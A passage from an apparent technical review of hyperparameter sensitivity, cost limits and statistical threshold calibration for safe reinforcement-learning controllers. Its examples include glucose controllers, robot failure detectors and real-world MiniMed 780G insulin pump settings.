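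One to three settings usually accounted for most of an algorithm's sensitivity, but they often differed between datasets. For ACT, an algorithm that predicts a short sequence of actions at a time, the learning rate mattered most overall, but the length of the sequence mattered more on several datasets, including a kitchen task and two with a humanoid robot. An engineer who relied on results from one robot task could therefore easily focus on the wrong setting in the next. On Atari games, by contrast, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm.

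Omi and colleagues measured importance by rank correlation, which is high when scores steadily rise or fall as a setting increases. It misses settings whose best value is in the middle. If five increasing history lengths scored 0.2, 0.8, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, the correlation would be zero. Variance-based indices would detect this pattern. A low rank correlation is therefore no reason to stop testing a setting that can do harm at both ends of its range.

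### How well defaults transfer

The fixed score in Adkins and colleagues' measure also tends to overestimate performance on new tasks, because the best configuration is chosen and scored on the same tasks. Designers usually need a configuration for a task that nobody has tried yet. In the invented example, a designer who had seen only task 2 would choose B, which scores 0.6 on task 1, and one who had seen only task 1 would choose A, which scores 0.3 on task 2. The average score on a new task is then 0.45, compared with the fixed score of 0.75.

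*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score for PPO, soft actor-critic and six soft actor-critic variants, from about 27,000 training runs on 14 tasks. It divides sensitivity by the tuned score, because an algorithm that always scores badly can't drop much under a fixed configuration. On the seven tasks with continuous actions, this relative sensitivity was 0.379 for PPO, 0.175 for soft actor-critic and 0.138 for the best variant.

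PPO's best shared configuration kept 62 per cent of its tuned score. When Kleuker and colleagues chose the configuration on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, PPO kept less than half, and the best variant fell from 86 per cent to about 75. The comparison probably exaggerates PPO's weakness, because they centred the search on a configuration tuned for soft actor-critic, and they acknowledge that a different centre could change the ranking. The drops are still a good reason to ask for the score on a task that wasn't used to choose the configuration.

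Omi and colleagues tried to produce better defaults from earlier searches. For each algorithm, they pooled the best 10 per cent of configurations from every training dataset and took the median of each numerical setting. They tested the resulting defaults with six algorithms on 25 environments not used to choose them. A score of 1 matches the average return in the recorded data.

| Configuration | Interquartile mean score | Average shortfall from 1 |
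|---|---|---|
| Defaults from a software library | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Defaults from other datasets | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Tuned for each dataset | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The new defaults recovered half of the benefit of full tuning with no trials on the new task, which suggests that good values on different tasks overlap considerably. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) checks for this overlap directly by testing whether the best-performing ranges of each setting coincide across nine neural-network training tasks.

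The library defaults did surprisingly badly. For each setting and dataset, Omi and colleagues worked out a region containing 80 per cent of the good values. For at least one algorithm, only 33 per cent of the library's defaults fell inside this region. Values drawn at random from the search range fell inside at least 52 per cent of the time for every algorithm, and the new defaults did so between 61 and 83 per cent of the time. Even if each setting had a 75 per cent chance of falling inside, a controller with five independent settings would have all five inside less than a quarter of the time, which may be why the other half of the benefit was out of reach.

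The table also shows why an interquartile mean is a poor summary for safety, because it leaves out the worst quarter of scores. If every tuned controller had scored 0.93, the average shortfall would be 0.07. It is 0.27, so some controllers must have fallen far short even after tuning.

Default settings can fail on safety tasks too. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that standard safe-learning methods were hard to train on a driving task with the defaults of OmniSafe, a widely used library. A tighter limit on how much each update could change the policy made training stable. This kind of failure is easy to notice, but a default that trained well and permitted slightly too many collisions would be harder to catch.

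An alternative is to retune the settings for each task. Omi and colleagues found that most of the improvement on robot tasks came within the first 25 to 50 trials. That many trials are easy to run in a simulator, but nobody could run even 25 trials of badly tuned insulin controllers on a patient.

### Equal success rates with different tolerance

In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer measured the share of tested configurations that succeed at least 90 per cent as often as the best one on each task. They compared four algorithms that learn from recorded data to reach any goal an operator specifies. Two tasks involve walking through mazes, and the other two involve handling objects. The 64 configurations varied the learning rate and the temperature, which sets how strongly the controller favours the recorded actions it rates most highly.

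| Algorithm | Medium maze | Large maze | Cube | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRL | 0.83 (66%) | 0.54 (17%) | 0.28 (8%) | 0.19 (3%) |
| QRL | 0.84 (59%) | 0.55 (23%) | 0.18 (2%) | 0.22 (8%) |
| GCIVL | 0.74 (3%) | 0.17 (2%) | 0.91 (56%) | 0.73 (41%) |
| GCIQL | 0.70 (3%) | 0.24 (14%) | 0.77 (28%) | 0.87 (47%) |

Each cell gives the best success rate, with the share of near-best configurations in brackets. GCIVL's best success rate was 0.74 in the medium maze and 0.73 on the Scene task, but only two of the 64 configurations came close to the best rate in the maze, compared with about 26 on Scene. A table of only the tuned success rates would make GCIVL look equally dependable on both tasks.

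The answer also depends on how close to the best a configuration has to be. If 80 per cent of the best success rate is enough, the share of GCIVL configurations that qualify in the medium maze rises from 3 to 28 per cent. This means accepting a success rate of 0.59 instead of 0.67. Whether GCIVL needs fine tuning on this task depends almost entirely on whether that difference matters to the operator.

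A large share of configurations can come close to the best result even when that result is poor. On Scene, a quarter of CRL's configurations reached 80 per cent of its best result, which was only 0.19. Töpperwien and colleagues therefore suggest also counting the configurations that reach a fixed success rate, where there is a meaningful one. This second measure suits safety better because the fixed level can be a violation rate that somebody has agreed to accept.

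The researchers divided training into four stages and started every configuration in the last stage from the same good controller. The shares in the table therefore show how well a trained controller tolerates different settings during the last quarter of training. Training from scratch with the same settings could go much worse.

The second is noise, which can make a plateau look like a peak. Each configuration had only about 50 test episodes. If 20 configurations all had a true success rate of 0.65, the luckiest would typically score about 0.78, and only about five would reach 90 per cent of that score. Retesting the best configuration with new seeds before counting its neighbours would remove most of this error.

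The tolerance depends on the whole controller, not just its learning algorithm. When Töpperwien and colleagues replaced the step that turns QRL's estimates into actions, which also meant adding a model of the robot's movement, the near-best share in the medium maze fell from 59 to 2 per cent.

### Adding a cost limit

The PPO, soft actor-critic, JumpStart and goal-reaching studies measured return or success, not safety violations. A configuration that works for every task by those measures could still be unsafe on all of them.

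Applying the sensitivity measure directly to a preference setting, such as a risk threshold, would make the problem worse, because tuning the threshold for the highest return on each task would usually select a loose one. Some comparisons come close to this. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tried several cost budgets for the rival methods and kept those with the best trade-off between safety and performance. This is fair to the rival methods, but for a controller that people will use, it makes more sense to fix the acceptable harm first and tune only the approximation settings.

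The following extension, which isn't part of the published measure, accounts for the cost limit. It takes each task's best score among configurations whose cost on that task is within the limit, and averages these scores. It then subtracts the best average score among configurations that stay within the limit on every task. If no configuration does, the second number doesn't exist, which is a more important result than any score.

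The closest published work is by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a fast simulator for safe reinforcement learning. They varied one setting at a time on three tasks, with three seeds per value, and reported both reward and cost but didn't combine them in this way. The table gives some of their results for P3O, a method that increases a penalty while cost is over the limit of 25. The clip limits how much each update can change the policy, and the entropy coefficient rewards the controller for varying its actions. Each cell gives reward, then cost.

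| Configuration | Goal | Push | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34.3, 24.7 | 34.0, 25.3 | 28.9, 32.2 |
| Clip of 0.1 | 37.4, 25.3 | 82.1, 25.9 | 116.4, 22.1 |
| Entropy coefficient of 0.02 | 36.4, 25.0 | 74.5, 25.7 | 65.8, 22.3 |
| Return-mixing parameter of 0.9 | 34.1, 25.1 | 38.0, 25.0 | 25.3, 27.2 |
| Entropy coefficient of 0 | 31.3, 24.0 | 9.8, 24.6 | 29.4, 23.5 |

If cost is ignored, a clip of 0.1 has the highest reward of the 11 tested configurations on every task, so the sensitivity is zero. With a strict cost limit of 25, that configuration fails on Goal and Push. Only the configuration with an entropy coefficient of 0 meets the limit on all three tasks, and its reward is very low. When each reward is divided by the highest on its task, the tuned score is 0.81 and the best fixed score is 0.40, so the sensitivity is 0.41.

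This large change comes from small violations. With a clip of 0.1, the controller exceeds the limit of 25 by 0.3 on one task and 0.9 on another, and with three seeds these excesses could easily be chance. If the limit were 26, the controller would comply on every task and the sensitivity would return to zero. Anyone using the extended measure should calculate it at several limits around the actual one, with enough seeds to distinguish 25 from 26.

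For most of the methods in these sweeps, cost stayed close to the limit while reward changed a lot. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that the safety of three methods is robust to the choice of settings. This is plausible because these methods keep adjusting the weight on cost until cost returns to the limit, so a bad learning rate lowers reward instead. The sweeps also partly test the step size for gradient updates of the multiplier. With a step size ten times larger, average cost was at most 0.2 above the limit on Goal and Push, but it was 28.3 on Reach.

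These sweeps, however, measure the final cost. In a separate experiment, Tomilin and colleagues measured the average excess over the cost limit during training, as a fraction of that limit. On a task in which a humanoid must stay below a set speed, P3O's average excess was larger than the cost limit itself, although it complied by the end. If a robot learns in the real world, violations during training also matter, and nobody has yet shown how they vary with the settings.

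For another method, PPOSauté, a fixed value doesn't transfer between tasks. The method gives the controller its remaining safety budget as an input and has a discount setting for that budget. With the default of 0.99, cost was 12.1 on Reach but 93.6 on Goal. Raising the discount to 0.999 cut the cost on Goal to 0.2, but reward on Goal fell below zero. Episode length may explain this. A discount of 0.99 corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead and 0.999 to about 1,000, while an episode lasts 200 steps on Reach and 1,000 on Goal. If that is right, designers need a rule that links the discount to episode length, and values between 0.99 and 0.999 would be the first to test.

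### Looking at the worst task

An average over tasks can also hide a failure on one of them. For P3O with a clip of 0.1, the average cost over the three tasks is 24.4, which is within the limit, although two of the tasks exceed it. A second extension of the sensitivity measure replaces both averages over tasks with the lowest score on any task. In the example with configurations A and B, the lowest score is 0.9 with separate tuning, 0.3 with A on every task, and 0.6 with B on every task. B is therefore the best fixed choice, and the worst-task sensitivity is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

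*TRACED* (2025) presents a method for choosing the mazes in which an agent trains, with two weights that are both 1.0 by default. The paper concludes that the method works well across a wide range of weights without extensive tuning. The average score on six test mazes was 0.64 with the default weights and between 0.36 and 0.54 with five nearby pairs. The lowest score on any of the six mazes fell much further, from 0.47 with the default weights to at most 0.01 with each of the five pairs. With four of those pairs, the agent failed almost completely in both corridor mazes. The paper used only one seed for the five pairs, so some of the failures may be bad luck, but the results don't support the claim of robustness.

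The same approach would suit the glucose controller, with each virtual patient as a task. For each adult, an experimenter would find the risk threshold that gives the most time in range while keeping time below 70 under the recommended 4 per cent. The experimenter would then look for a single threshold that meets this goal for all ten adults. There may not be one, since the adults averaged 4.2 per cent at the default threshold and varied widely. Testing seven thresholds with ten seeds each would take about 28 hours on a laptop, if the reported 144 seconds covers one patient. Without further training runs, the experimenter could then choose the threshold on nine patients and test it on the tenth, repeating this for each patient, to estimate how well it would work for a new one.

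## Choosing a threshold from calibration data

Choosing a threshold on nine patients and testing it on the tenth shows how well the choice transfers, but leaves open how much harm the threshold should allow and how sure anyone can be that the harm stays within that amount. A designer can settle both beforehand by stating a tolerance, such as violations in at most 5 per cent of runs, and a rule for turning results into a threshold. The designer then collects calibration data, meaning runs kept apart from training and final testing, and applies the rule. Because the tolerance and rule are already fixed, the designer can't loosen the threshold after a disappointing result.

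### Simple selection rules

Kwon and colleagues use a two-step rule to choose a fixed value for λ, their multiplier on predicted cost. They tried eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks and ruled out large ones that lost more than a quarter of the return. From the rest, they kept the values whose return wasn't clearly below the return at λ = 0, judged by a band of two standard errors, and took the one with the lowest violation rate. This gave 0.3 in two environments, 1 in a third and 10 in a fourth. In the fifth, a car-driving task, no value passed, so they used the one whose return came closest.

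On new tasks, the chosen multipliers lowered the violation rate in all five environments, but not by much. The largest drop was from 21.0 to 17.4 per cent and the smallest was 0.2 percentage points. A small improvement is to be expected, because the rule limits the loss of return first, reduces violations only within that limit, and sets no acceptable violation rate. With few runs, the standard errors are also wide, so a multiplier that loses a lot of return can still pass. For a safety setting, it makes more sense to keep the multipliers with an acceptable violation rate first and then choose the one with the highest return.

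*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) uses a quantile rule to set the threshold for a controller that drives a car in changing traffic conditions. A shield becomes stricter when the forecast change exceeds a limit on what the controller can handle. That limit is a high quantile of the sizes of past changes after which the violation rate stayed below a tolerated level.

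This rule is flawed because it ignores the changes from which the controller didn't recover. Suppose the controller recovered from 90 of 100 small changes and 10 of 100 large ones. The 95th percentile of the 100 changes it recovered from is a large change, so the limit would permit changes from which it recovers only one time in ten. The recovery period is also too long. It lasts 1,000 steps, and in the main experiment the traffic has a 50 per cent chance of changing at every step, so about 500 further changes happen during each period. We can therefore learn very little from the violation rate over that period about the change that started it.

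### Conformal risk control

Suppose a designer tests a finished insulin controller in 200 independent runs and counts a run as a violation if glucose ever falls below 54 mg/dL. Conformal risk control, the method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, chooses the loosest threshold τ for which

(V(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where V(τ) is the number of runs with a violation at that threshold, n is the number of runs and α is the tolerance. With 200 runs and a tolerance of 5 per cent, V(τ) + 1 can be at most 10.05, so the rule allows 9 violations. For a graded loss between 0 and B, with an average of R̂(τ), the condition becomes

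n/(n + 1) × R̂(τ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the next run, which hasn't happened yet, as a violation. If we knew how the next run would turn out at every threshold, we could choose the loosest threshold with violations in at most 5 per cent of all 201 runs. The next run is equally likely to be any of the 201, so its chance of being a violation would be at most 5 per cent. The actual rule counts the next run as a violation whatever its outcome, so it gives either this threshold or a stricter one, and the 5 per cent limit still holds.

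The argument needs three assumptions. First, the runs must be exchangeable, which means every order of them is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this. Second, a stricter threshold must never add a violation to any run. Third, the strictest setting must meet the tolerance in every run. If violations are recorded as yes or no, this means it must have none. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which uses the method to set how conservative a controller is, also states this last condition. An insulin controller might not meet it, since exercise can cause low blood sugar even when the controller gives no insulin.

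The assumption about stricter thresholds is easy to satisfy for single actions. *CORA* (2026) applies the method to programs that operate a phone on a user's behalf. An action counts as a loss only if it is harmful and the program carries it out, so refusing more actions can't increase the loss. But the tolerance applies to all proposed actions, including the refused ones. *CORA* describes a tolerance of 0.01 as limiting harm to 1 per cent of the actions the program takes by itself, but if the program carries out only a fifth of its proposals, up to 5 per cent of the actions it takes could be harmful.

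A stricter threshold can do harm over a whole run. For example, withholding insulin now may lead to higher glucose, a larger dose later and then low glucose. In the sweep by Kwon and colleagues, violation rates in two navigation environments sometimes rose as λ increased. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the assumption that loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the tolerance.

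They also suggest counting a run as a violation at a given threshold if it has one there or at any stricter threshold. This restores the guarantee but may produce a very strict threshold. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead proves guarantees for stable selection rules, roughly those whose choice would hardly change with one more data point.

The guarantee is an average over possible sets of calibration data as well as over the next run, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. If the designer can choose any threshold and violations increase smoothly, the true violation rate of the chosen threshold averages 4.98 per cent, but it is above 5 per cent for about 45 per cent of calibration sets. An experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues on finding tumours in images shows a similar spread. With 1,000 calibration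 images and a tolerance of 10 per cent, the average error over 1,000 repeats was 9.87 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. This may be acceptable to a company that calibrates hundreds of different devices, but a hospital that calibrates one controller, once, probably wants more assurance about the threshold it gets.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for choosing a threshold whose true violation rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ.

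1. List the candidate thresholds. Presume that each one has a violation rate above α until the data show otherwise.
2. Count the violations at each threshold and calculate a p-value, the probability of so few violations if the true rate were exactly α. For yes-or-no violations this is P(Bin(n, α) ≤ V), where Bin is the binomial distribution.
3. Certify thresholds with small p-values, using a correction that keeps the chance of certifying any bad threshold at or below δ.
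4. Choose any certified threshold, such as the one with the highest return. If there are none, don't use the controller.

The method doesn't require stricter thresholds to be safer, so it would suit Kwon and colleagues' multipliers. The designer can also use the same data to choose among certified thresholds, but the runs must be independent and come from a fixed distribution.

If the true violation rate is 5 per cent, the probability of four or fewer violations in 200 runs is 2.6 per cent, and the probability of five or fewer is 6.2 per cent. A designer who wants 95 per cent confidence in a single threshold chosen beforehand can therefore accept at most four violations.

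Testing ten thresholds makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck. If all ten had a true rate just over 5 per cent and their results were independent, the chance that at least one had four or fewer violations would be nearly a quarter. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, so a threshold passes only if its p-value is at most 0.5 per cent. Two violations give a p-value of 0.23 per cent and three give 0.90 per cent, so a threshold can have at most two violations.

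| Rule, with 200 runs and a 5% tolerance | Violations allowed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 9 | The next run's chance of a violation is at most 5%, averaged over calibration sets |
| Exact binomial test of one threshold | 4 | 95% confidence that this threshold's rate is at most 5% |
| Ten thresholds with Bonferroni | 2 | 95% confidence that every certified threshold's rate is at most 5% |

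The stricter limits reject more thresholds that meet the tolerance. A threshold with a true violation rate of 2 per cent, well within the tolerance, passes the single test 63 per cent of the time but the Bonferroni-corrected test only 24 per cent of the time. More runs would help, as would a better way of testing several thresholds.

Fixed-sequence testing is one such way. The designer orders the thresholds before seeing the data, usually from strictest to loosest, then tests each in turn at the full 5 per cent level and stops at the first failure. No correction is needed because the procedure can't certify any bad threshold unless the earliest bad one passes, which has at most a 5 per cent chance of happening. Here is an invented set of results.

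| Risk threshold | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in 200 runs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 | 21 | 30 |

Bonferroni certifies thresholds up to 0.20, fixed-sequence testing certifies them up to 0.25, and conformal risk control chooses 0.35. The difference between the two tests can be much larger in practice. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which calibrates a threshold for safe learning from recorded data, compared the two tests on a grid of 12 values. On a navigation task, Bonferroni certified a threshold in 29.5 per cent of repeated draws of the data, and fixed-sequence testing in 65.4 per cent.

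The same paper reports that certification on HalfCheetah succeeded in only 25 per cent of draws, and that the certified choice broke the limit in 21 per cent of those. Only about 5 per cent of all draws ended in a false certificate, but the 21 per cent rate is the one that applies to someone who holds a certificate. When good thresholds are rare or only just good enough, a larger share of certificates are due to luck. The paper therefore also calculates an upper bound on this share, which was 52 per cent for HalfCheetah.

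### Bounds after few or no violations

Inverting the binomial test gives an upper bound on the violation rate. If the true rate equalled this bound, the probability of seeing the observed number of violations or fewer would be exactly 5 per cent. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this approach, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to estimate failure rates of learned policies, and resets the simulator before each episode to keep the episodes independent. Four violations in 200 runs give an upper bound of 4.5 per cent. Nine violations, the most that conformal risk control would allow, give 7.7 per cent.

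If n runs produce no violations, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound p on the violation rate solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n. Two hundred runs without a violation are therefore consistent with a rate of up to 1.5 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 5 per cent takes 59 such runs, and showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. No calibration rule can replace those runs when the harm is rare but serious.

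When each run takes a lot of time or money, a designer wants to stop testing as soon as the evidence is good enough. Checking an ordinary p-value after every run and stopping when it falls below 5 per cent isn't valid, because each check adds another chance of getting a low value by luck. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes a version of Learn then Test that avoids this problem, using the choice of a robot's control policy as an example.

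The method keeps a running score of the evidence that a threshold is safe. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.99/0.95 after a clean run and by 0.01/0.05 after a violation. The threshold is certified if the score reaches 20. If the true violation rate is 5 per cent or more, the score doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. A controller with no violations passes after 73 runs, and one with a single violation along the way passes after 113. The designer can also drop thresholds that are doing badly and use the remaining runs to test better ones. The drawback is that a threshold with four violations in 200 runs would pass the fixed test but wouldn't yet have passed this one.

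### When the threshold changes the data

Changing a controller's threshold changes the situations it faces next, whereas changing an image classifier's threshold doesn't change the next image. If an insulin controller with a threshold of 0.25 gave a dose with a predicted risk of 0.20, the log records what happened next, but not what would have happened with a threshold of 0.15. With the lower threshold, the controller would have refused the dose, glucose would have been higher an hour later, and every decision after that might have been different.

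*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which calibrating on data from safe runs produces a controller that always fails. A quantity x must stay at or above zero. The designer's model predicts that a positive input raises x, but a positive input actually lowers it. The old controller always applies an input of −0.3, which raises x, so every run is safe. The designer measures the model's errors in these runs and uses their 90th percentile, about 1.34, as a safety margin. To satisfy this margin, the new controller applies a positive input of at least 0.84, which drives x below zero from every starting point. The model's error in the new runs is always larger than the margin.

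The most reliable remedy is to run the controller separately at each candidate threshold. Ten thresholds with 200 runs each require 2,000 runs, which is often feasible in a simulator. The runs at different thresholds can share the same 200 patients, meal times and random seeds, because Learn then Test allows the p-values to depend on each other.

On real machines, a designer can move the setting in small steps and collect new data after each one. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add an allowance for how much the next controller will differ from the current one. If r is the current margin, q is the error quantile measured with it, and r′ is the next margin, their rule requires

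r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where κ limits how much the error can change per unit of change in the margin. With r = 1, q = 0.4 and κ = 0.2, the next margin is 0.5 instead of 0.4. The difficulty is κ, which someone has to derive or estimate for the real system. The formula for it grows exponentially with the length of a run, and the proof that the margins settle near the right value requires κ to be below one third.

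Another approach reuses old data by weighting it. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start from a policy known to be safe. If the safe policy takes some action 10 per cent of the time and a new policy would take it 30 per cent of the time, each recorded instance of that action counts three times. Their method limits these ratios so that the new policy can't move too far from the safe one. They warn against estimating the risk of many policies and choosing the boldest that appears safe, since this favours policies whose risk the data happen to understate.

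Their experiments cover medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules. Weighting whole runs of a physical controller would be much harder, because the ratios for the individual decisions multiply. If a new insulin policy made each recorded dose only 5 per cent more likely, the weight for a day of 480 decisions would be about 15 billion.

The guarantee of Prinster and colleagues again holds on average. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that aims for high confidence while the policy keeps changing. Learn then Test doesn't directly apply here, because each policy affects the data for the next, so the observations are not independent. The method estimates the largest amount by which the data might understate any candidate's risk, adds this amount to each candidate's estimated risk,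 and keeps only the candidates that stay within the tolerance. However, the guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the number of rounds grows and gives no firm assurance about the first few hundred.

### Runs, time steps and patients

Two hundred one-day runs contain 96,000 insulin decisions, but these aren't independent, so using 96,000 as the sample size in the formulas would make the bounds far too tight. The sample size should be the number of independent units, which here is normally the number of runs.

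Even runs may not be independent. Suppose the 200 runs are ten days from each of 20 patients, with no violations. The bound of 1.5 per cent is reasonable for how often these 20 patients will have violations, as long as their days are independent. For new patients, there are only 20 independent units, and as many as 14 per cent of patients could be prone to violations. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates uncertainty about each task (here, each patient) from uncertainty about new tasks. More runs on a task make the estimate for that task more precise, but reducing the uncertainty about new tasks requires more tasks.

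Retraining raises the same issue, because two hundred runs of one trained controller provide evidence about that controller, and another training seed could produce a worse one. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) treats each policy as one calibration data point to limit how often its procedure approves an unsafe policy. The guarantee requires the new policy to come from the same process as the calibration policies, so it fails if, for example, a team calibrates on all its policies but submits only the one with the highest return.

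### Changed conditions and adaptive thresholds

All these guarantees assume that conditions stay the same. If a designer knew that new conditions could make any kind of run at most twice as common, halving the tolerance during calibration would be enough. With 200 runs, conformal risk control would then allow four violations instead of nine. But nobody knows this factor for a new sensor or a patient who has just taken up running. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) covers cases where using a model changes the conditions, and it also recalibrates in stages.

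Adaptive methods adjust the threshold during use instead. A common update is

τₜ₊₁ = τₜ + η(α − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.01, an error lowers the threshold by 0.0095 and each step without one raises it by 0.0005. Over a long period, errors settle at about 5 per cent even if conditions change. But the threshold gets there by rising until errors occur, which is acceptable for false alarms and much less so for crashes. The long-run average also permits a burst of errors straight after a change.

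The definition of an error also matters. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adapts the threshold at which a safety filter takes over from the normal controller. An error is a step on which the filter left the normal controller in charge and the estimated safety then fell below a limit. The method bounds the long-run rate of these errors, but the bound doesn't directly limit real accidents because the safety estimate comes from a learned network.

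Kwon and colleagues compared their fixed multipliers with a λ that changes after every episode. On new tasks, the adaptive λ had a lower violation rate in three environments, the same rate in one, and a higher rate in the Ant environment (18.4 per cent compared with 17.4). The adaptive λ starts at zero, so the first episode has no extra protection.

### Calibrated failure detectors for robots

Several recent systems detect robot failures by scoring each moment of a run and raising an alarm when the score crosses a threshold set from calibration data. The simplest version in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) takes the highest score from each successful calibration run and sets the threshold so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs would ever cross it. Using one score per run avoids treating correlated time steps as independent. *SAFE* (2025)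 and *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) use thresholds that vary over the course of a run, but they also aim to limit false alarms on successful runs.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets its threshold at the 0.9 quantile of the highest scores, for a target false alarm rate of 10 per cent. Meeting such a target depends partly on a small correction to the quantile. With 20 calibration runs, the plain 0.9 quantile is the 18th lowest score, and a new successful run has a 14 per cent chance of exceeding it. Conformal prediction uses the 19th lowest, which reduces the chance to 9.5 per cent. With 200 runs, the two methods differ by less than half a percentage point. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the uncorrected quantile, so it calls its error level approximate.

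*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) presents a detector for two-armed robots and calls its false-alarm rate guaranteed. But the detector's threshold is averaged over 32 random splits of the calibration runs, and the standard proof covers a threshold from a single split, not an average of several. The paper acknowledges that worn hardware, drifting sensors or a change in how operators behave can invalidate the calibration.

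These targets apply to alarms during successful runs. They don't limit missed failures, and a detector with random scores could meet them. Setting a limit on missed failures requires calibration runs that failed. Even if the detector caught the failures in all 30 of 30 such runs, its true miss rate could be almost 10 per cent.

When a detector has a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, the share of its alarms that are correct can be well below 90 per cent. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail and the detector catches 40 of them. It also raises an alarm in about 95 of the 950 successful runs, so only about 30 per cent of its alarms are correct.

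### What people still have to choose

The tolerance is a preference setting, like the cost limits used in training, and can't be estimated from data. It needs a unit as well as a percentage. Five per cent of days means a low about every three weeks for each patient, while 5 per cent of patients could mean daily lows for a few people and none for the rest. The confidence level is a separate choice, and the designer should fix it before counting any violations.

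Someone also has to choose the risk score. The guarantees hold for any score, however poor, because they depend on observed violations, which already reflect the prediction errors that would otherwise inflate the true risk limit. But a poor score makes the controller far less useful. Suppose 20 per cent of proposed actions are harmful and the tolerance is 5 per cent of proposals. With a perfect score, the controller could meet this by refusing 15 per cent of its actions, but with a score unrelated to harm it would have to refuse 75 per cent. The violations must also come from an outcome independent of the score, such as a measured low.

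The result applies only to conditions like those used for calibration. The virtual patients in the glucose experiments ate regular meals, so calibrating 0.25 on them would provide no guarantee for someone who skips lunch or eats at midnight. A designer could include such days in the proportions expected in use, but frequent violations on rare days can then go unnoticed among good results on common ones. Calibrating separately for each condition avoids this but requires another 200 runs for every condition.

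## Evidence from deployed systems

Records from real use include skipped meals, faulty sensors, distracted people and combinations of events that nobody thought to simulate. But they are harder to interpret than experimental results, because the settings are chosen by a patient, doctor or company, often for reasons connected with safety, rather than assigned to each run by a researcher.

The two systems considered here, an insulin pump and a self-driving test car, are not controllers trained end to end. The pump uses a classical feedback formula and updates some of its internal values from the wearer's recent insulin needs. The car's software relied partly on machine learning, but engineers wrote the rules that mattered in its fatal crash. Both still had settings much like a learned controller's, including some that determine how the past affects a decision.

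### Two settings on an insulin pump

Medtronic's MiniMed 780G insulin pump adjusts the wearer's background insulin and gives automatic correction doses. Bassi, Spacco and colleagues (2025) describe its two main settings in *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings*. The glucose target can be 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL. The active insulin time, from two to eight hours, is how long a dose counts as active in the pump's calculations.

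The active insulin time is the pump setting most like a history length, because it determines how long the pump counts earlier doses. Suppose a wearer received four units 90 minutes ago and the pump assumed that insulin wears off at a constant rate. With a setting of two hours, one unit would still be active. With three hours, two units would be, so the pump would reduce the next correction by more. A shorter time therefore makes the pump more aggressive.

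Medtronic recommends a target of 100 and an active insulin time of two hours. *Celebrating the Data from 100,000 Real-World Users of the MiniMed™ 780G System* (Choudhary, Arrieta and colleagues, 2024) analyses data uploaded by users in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A Medtronic product sheet (2025) adds the number of those users who kept to the recommended settings. *Time in Tight Glucose Range in Type 1 Diabetes* (Castañeda, Arrieta and colleagues, 2024) reports results for children and older users separately. The last two rows give figures that Bassi and colleagues quote from a 2022 analysis of 12,870 users.

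| Group | Target and active insulin time | Users | 70–180 mg/dL | Below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages (Choudhary) | Any | 101,629 | 72.3% | 2.0% |
| All ages (Choudhary) | 100, 2 hours | 6,531 | 78.8% | 2.2% |
| 15 and under (Castañeda) | Any other | 3,557 | 70.8% | About 2.8% |
| 15 and under (Castañeda) | 100, 2 hours | 205 | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Over 15 (Castañeda) | Any other | 9,189 | 73.5% | About 2.0% |
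| Over 15 (Castañeda) | 100, 2 hours | 510 | 80.6% | 2.2% |
| Children (2022 analysis) | 110, 2 hours | Not quoted | 76.5% | 2.7% |
| Children (2022 analysis) | 100, 2 hours | Not quoted | 78.9% | 3.6% |

The figures marked "about" are inferred from the averages for all users and for those on the recommended settings. The groups come from the same upload service over overlapping years, so they almost certainly share many users and aren't independent evidence. Most of the researchers on the Castañeda study work for Medtronic.

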